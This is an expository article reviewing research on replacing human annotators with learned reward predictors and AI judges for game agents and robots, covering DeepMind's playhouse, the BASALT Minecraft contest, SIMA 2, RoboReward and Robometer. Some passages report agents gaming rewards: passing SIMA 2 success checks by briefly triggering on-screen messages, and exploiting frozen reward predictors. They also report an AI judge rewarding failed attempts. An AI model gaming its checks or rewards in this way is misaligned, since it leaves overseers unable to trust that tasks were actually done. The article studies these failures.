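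For such questions, a second language model can replace the human annotator. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had a model compare pairs of answers against written principles, then trained the predictor for harmlessness on its choices. Human comparisons still covered helpfulness. An AI judge can also score answers directly, with no separate predictor, as in training with rubrics. Researchers now use both methods for game agents and robots.

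### DeepMind's playhouse

The playhouse is a simulated home in which two players move about and talk. The setter gives instructions or asks questions, and the solver responds. DeepMind wanted an agent to play the solver, and first trained it to imitate recordings of two people playing. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) explains that the agent could not start from random behaviour because people would have had to interact with it on an enormous scale, and they are more willing to continue with a partner that shows some basic intelligence.

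Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) then added human judgments in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators watched a single session and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went backwards. If the setter asked for a tissue roll in the bathtub, picking up the roll earned a positive mark and dropping it on the floor a negative one. Annotators did not compare clips, because two five-minute sessions with different rooms, objects and requests have too little in common.

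The predictor treats a mark as a comparison between two moments of the same session. It gives a value $U(x_{\le t})$ to everything seen and said up to time $t$. If there is a positive mark between $t_1$ and $t_2$, the loss is

$$-\log S\big(U(x_{\le t_2}) - U(x_{\le t_1})\big)$$

where $S$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model. A negative mark reverses the difference. If both kinds of mark lie between two moments, the system ignores the pair.

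At each step, the agent receives the change in this value:

$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t})$$

This resembles the reward for changes in progress that would have helped in Montezuma's Revenge. Chen and colleagues construct the reward for their simulated four-legged robot in the same way.

Training in the playhouse took far more human work than the 2017 experiments. Annotators made 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 sessions, over 900 times as many judgments as an Atari game received. Watching every session once at normal speed would take about 30,000 hours. The researchers also created artificial mistakes by giving a third of the sessions an instruction or reply from elsewhere. This taught the predictor to give no credit for sensible behaviour that doesn't answer the request.

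The agent trained in a simulator that restored the room from an old session and replayed the setter's recorded words while the agent acted freely. This setup is poorly suited to conversation because a replayed setter can't answer questions. The agent also kept imitating people during this training, which limited how far it could stray from human behavior, much as the penalty does for a language model.

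People who then played with the agent rated 89% of the interactions successful, which Abramson and colleagues report as 92% of the human level in one place and 93% in another. In a scripted test of putting one object next to another, the agent succeeded about twice as often as one trained only to imitate people.

Agents trained on the hard-coded rewards of six scripted tests did well on those tests but poorly in 162 situations taken from sessions with people, presumably because people phrase requests in so many ways. This result is better evidence for learned rewards than the 2017 robot tasks, where a simple formula already captured the goal.

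New judgments of the improved agent helped further. For the request to build a tower, Abramson and colleagues collected 55,000 sessions, trained the agent, collected another 66,000 and trained it again. After the second round, the agent scored better than people on the researchers' tower test. The method improved the agent's question answering less than its ability to move objects. The researchers warn that annotators may mark only what looks like progress at the time, which could make an agent avoid a necessary detour.

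*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) followed the language-model recipe more closely in another three-dimensional game, with synthetic preferences. Its agent learned to head consistently for one chosen jump pad. As in the playhouse, the predictor started from the imitation-trained agent's network, which helped it learn preferences from the screen image.

### BASALT

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first BASALT contest, which set four tasks in Minecraft, a game of exploring and building with blocks. The tasks were to find a cave, make a scenic waterfall and photograph it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house that fits the village. The organisers supplied a description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward. Teams could use any method. Hired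 judges watched pairs of videos and chose the better attempt, and a rating system called TrueSkill turned their choices into scores. Human comparisons therefore measured success even for agents that had not trained on them.

The team in third place built a system modelled on that of Ibarz and colleagues but ran out of time to collect human answers. It instead labelled clips by rule, ranking a person's clips above an agent's, an agent's above a random policy's, and late clips above early ones. The predictor matched these labels more than 80% of the time, but the learned reward made no visible difference to the agent, and the team left it out of its final entry. A network can tell a person's play from an agent's by cues such as how smoothly the camera moves, without learning much about waterfalls.

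In 2022 the organisers added VPT, a model trained on recordings of Minecraft players, and encouraged teams to improve it with human feedback. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these scores:

| Entry | Approach | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp | Scripts and trained object detectors | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
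| UniTeam | Copies actions from similar recorded situations | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitation | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and human comparisons | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Aimed to learn a reward from comparisons | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Better of two expert players | – | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |

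The report's text also gives the winner an overall score of 2.09, but the winner's four task scores average 0.73. People did better than the winner by either figure. The two teams that used comparisons finished slightly below plain imitation.

The contest's limits probably account for part of this. The organisers retrained each leading entry with at most ten hours of human feedback and four days on one graphics card, for all four tasks together. At Minecraft's normal 20 steps per second, one copy of the game runs about 7 million steps in four days. The 2017 system used 50 million for a single Atari game. BASALT shows that comparisons were not a quick way to improve a Minecraft agent, but it did not test what they could achieve if the agent had more practice.

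The best recent results come from a system that uses no human judgments in training. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, start with a video model that has watched people play. It generates the next moments of a successful attempt, and a second network guesses which keys and mouse movements would produce them. At first the guesses are poor, but each attempt shows what some action actually did, and the second network learns from that. After five hours of play per task, the agent, called Mirror, had these success rates:

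| Task | Mirror | GoUp | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 82% | 36% | 95% |
| Make a waterfall | 36% | 36% | 100% |
| Build an animal pen | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| Build a house | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Ryu and colleagues scored these attempts as successes or failures, so the table's figures are not on the same scale as the contest's ratings. The agents' percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests eleven attempts per task. If so, a difference of two attempts would be 18 percentage points, and only large gaps mean much. GoUp relied on action sequences that its programmers had written in advance for its waterfalls, pens and houses. No system that learned its behaviour built an acceptable pen or house, so demonstrations have not solved BASALT either.

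### SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent for commercial video games that combines most of the alternatives to human comparisons. The agent builds on the language model Gemini. It learns first from recordings of people, then from tasks that each consist of a starting situation, an instruction and a program that checks for success.

Evaluation programs are hard to write for games that don't reveal their internal state. Some of the programs read messages on the screen, and an agent could pass by triggering the right message on its way to something else. The team now requires the message to stay visible for several seconds, and in some tasks the agent must also stop acting once it has finished.

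For a game that SIMA 2 had never trained on, the researchers had Gemini propose tasks and judge videos of the agent. Gemini scored each video from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, using a rubric that covered whether the agent completed the task and how directly. The researchers used human comparisons to calibrate this judge instead of training a predictor, adjusting the rubric until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of pairs.

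On a fixed set of tasks, the agent's scores rose over successive rounds until all of them passed 50, and some exceeded those of human players. But the scores use the same rubric as the reward, so they can't show whether the agent plays better or has learned to do things that Gemini scores too highly. Separate human ratings would be a stronger test.

### Why robots need a different learning algorithm

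The policy-gradient algorithms of 2017 learn from fresh experience and then discard it. A robot arm that acts ten times a second would need 58 days without a break to take the 50 million steps of an Atari training run. Someone would also have to put the objects back after each attempt, and the robot's joints and grippers would wear out. Torne and colleagues consider PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, too inefficient for real robots, so their Freeform Preference Learning trains on stored runs instead. Even Human Guided Exploration needed many hours of practice on a real robot.

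A faster approach is to start from a policy that has already learned many tasks by imitation. Many such policies are diffusion policies, which begin with random noise and gradually refine it into an action. The DSRL algorithm learns which starting noise leads to good actions, without changing the policy's weights. It has much less to learn than an algorithm that trains a whole policy, so thousands of steps can be enough.

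A robot learning a new task needs a reward, but collecting hundreds of human comparisons for each task would be tedious. Earlier researchers instead had a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, compare images for one task at a time. More recent projects train one reward predictor for many robots and tasks, so a user only has to type an instruction.

### RoboReward

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language model to watch a robot's complete attempt at a task and score it from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). They chose a five-point scale after finding in simulation that robots learned faster when a trained model scored their progress than when one judged only success or failure.

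Most public robot recordings show successes, so a predictor can't learn from them what failure looks like. Lee and colleagues created failed examples from successful ones by keeping the video and changing its instruction. For example, a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, so that the robot appears to stop before finishing. Another AI model checked the labels. The training set, which also included recordings of real failures from a robot evaluation project, had 45,072 examples.

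People checked all 2,831 examples in the final test. The 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward was off by 0.67 points on average, the lowest error of the 22 models tested. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialised in robotics, by 0.91. All 22 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about today's general models. Without the manufactured failures, the error of the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

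Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks with DSRL, for 6,000 steps each. Of the experiments described here, this one most directly measures what is lost when the human judge is replaced.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

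Each entry has only 20 trials, too few to measure precisely how much is lost by using RoboReward instead of the person. The gap between them is five successes on the first task and two on the second. The person also gave only a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while the models used the five-point scale. The much larger gap to Gemini is harder to attribute to chance, and it fits the simulated tests, in which robots trained with more accurate predictors performed better.

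The saving in human effort is modest here. An attempt lasted at most 70 steps, so 6,000 steps contain at least 86 attempts, and judging them would take a person a few minutes. The person has to stay near the robot anyway if its surroundings need resetting. A general predictor is more valuable when many robots practise at once or the algorithm needs a reward at every step.

### Robometer

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, built a network that predicts a reward at every step. They trained it on over a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot and of people's hands, using both scores and comparisons. For a successful recording of $T$ frames, the target score at frame $t$ is the progress made, $t/T$. This target makes little sense for a failed attempt, in which the robot may get close to the goal and then drop everything, so Liang and colleagues also train the network to pick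 the better of two videos.

No annotator makes these comparisons. The researchers derive them from the data by rule:

- An expert's attempt beats a failed attempt at the same task.
- A video of the requested task beats a video of a different task.
- A video that runs forwards beats a copy that rewinds partway, as if the robot had undone its work.

All videos supply eight frames to the network, so it can't use their length as a clue.

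The researchers used 976 recordings from outside the training data to test how well the final rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Their measure, Kendall's $\tau$, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, which would mean 82% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. The two versions of RoboReward reached 0.50 and 0.47. The gain from comparisons resembles the 2017 finding that they can teach more than scores, although these comparisons come from rules.

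On a real robot arm, DSRL with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85% on one task in at most 45 minutes, and from 20% to 70% on a task with two stages. With the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward, the final success rates were 55% and 20%. That model often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. The comparison omits the 8-billion-parameter version, which was clearly more accurate on RoboReward's own test, and it compares Robometer with another model rather than a person. A person still reset the scene between attempts.

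### What a human judge would notice

The AI judges make mistakes that a person would rarely make. In RoboReward's trials, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and 2 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks to an attempt that ended with the gripper still holding a toy monkey above the towel. When the researchers asked it to describe the video with the closed drawer, its description included a firm grasp and a successful pull, apparently filling in what normally happens when a gripper approaches a handle.

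Different annotators' mistakes mostly cancel out, but a single model that judges every attempt can make the same mistake repeatedly. Liang and colleagues point out that Robometer can't detect contact forces, or tell whether a grip is secure until the object visibly slips. A person watching the same video has the same limitation, but a person standing beside the robot can tug on the object or hear the robot strain.

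A general predictor also measures only the robot's progress on the instruction. It would not learn from Robometer's rules that plating toast with a spatula is more hygienic than using a gripper, unless the failed recordings happened to show this. If a model compares two backflips in the user's place, the user can't discover a preference by watching them. The user has to put the goal into words first, although words can describe more than a formula can.

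Both robot predictors also stayed fixed while the robot trained, like the frozen predictors that Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents learned to exploit. The robots practised for only 6,000 to 10,000 steps and could only steer a policy that already imitated people, so they had little opportunity to find such exploits. Longer training would be a harder test and would need a person to check the robot from time to time.
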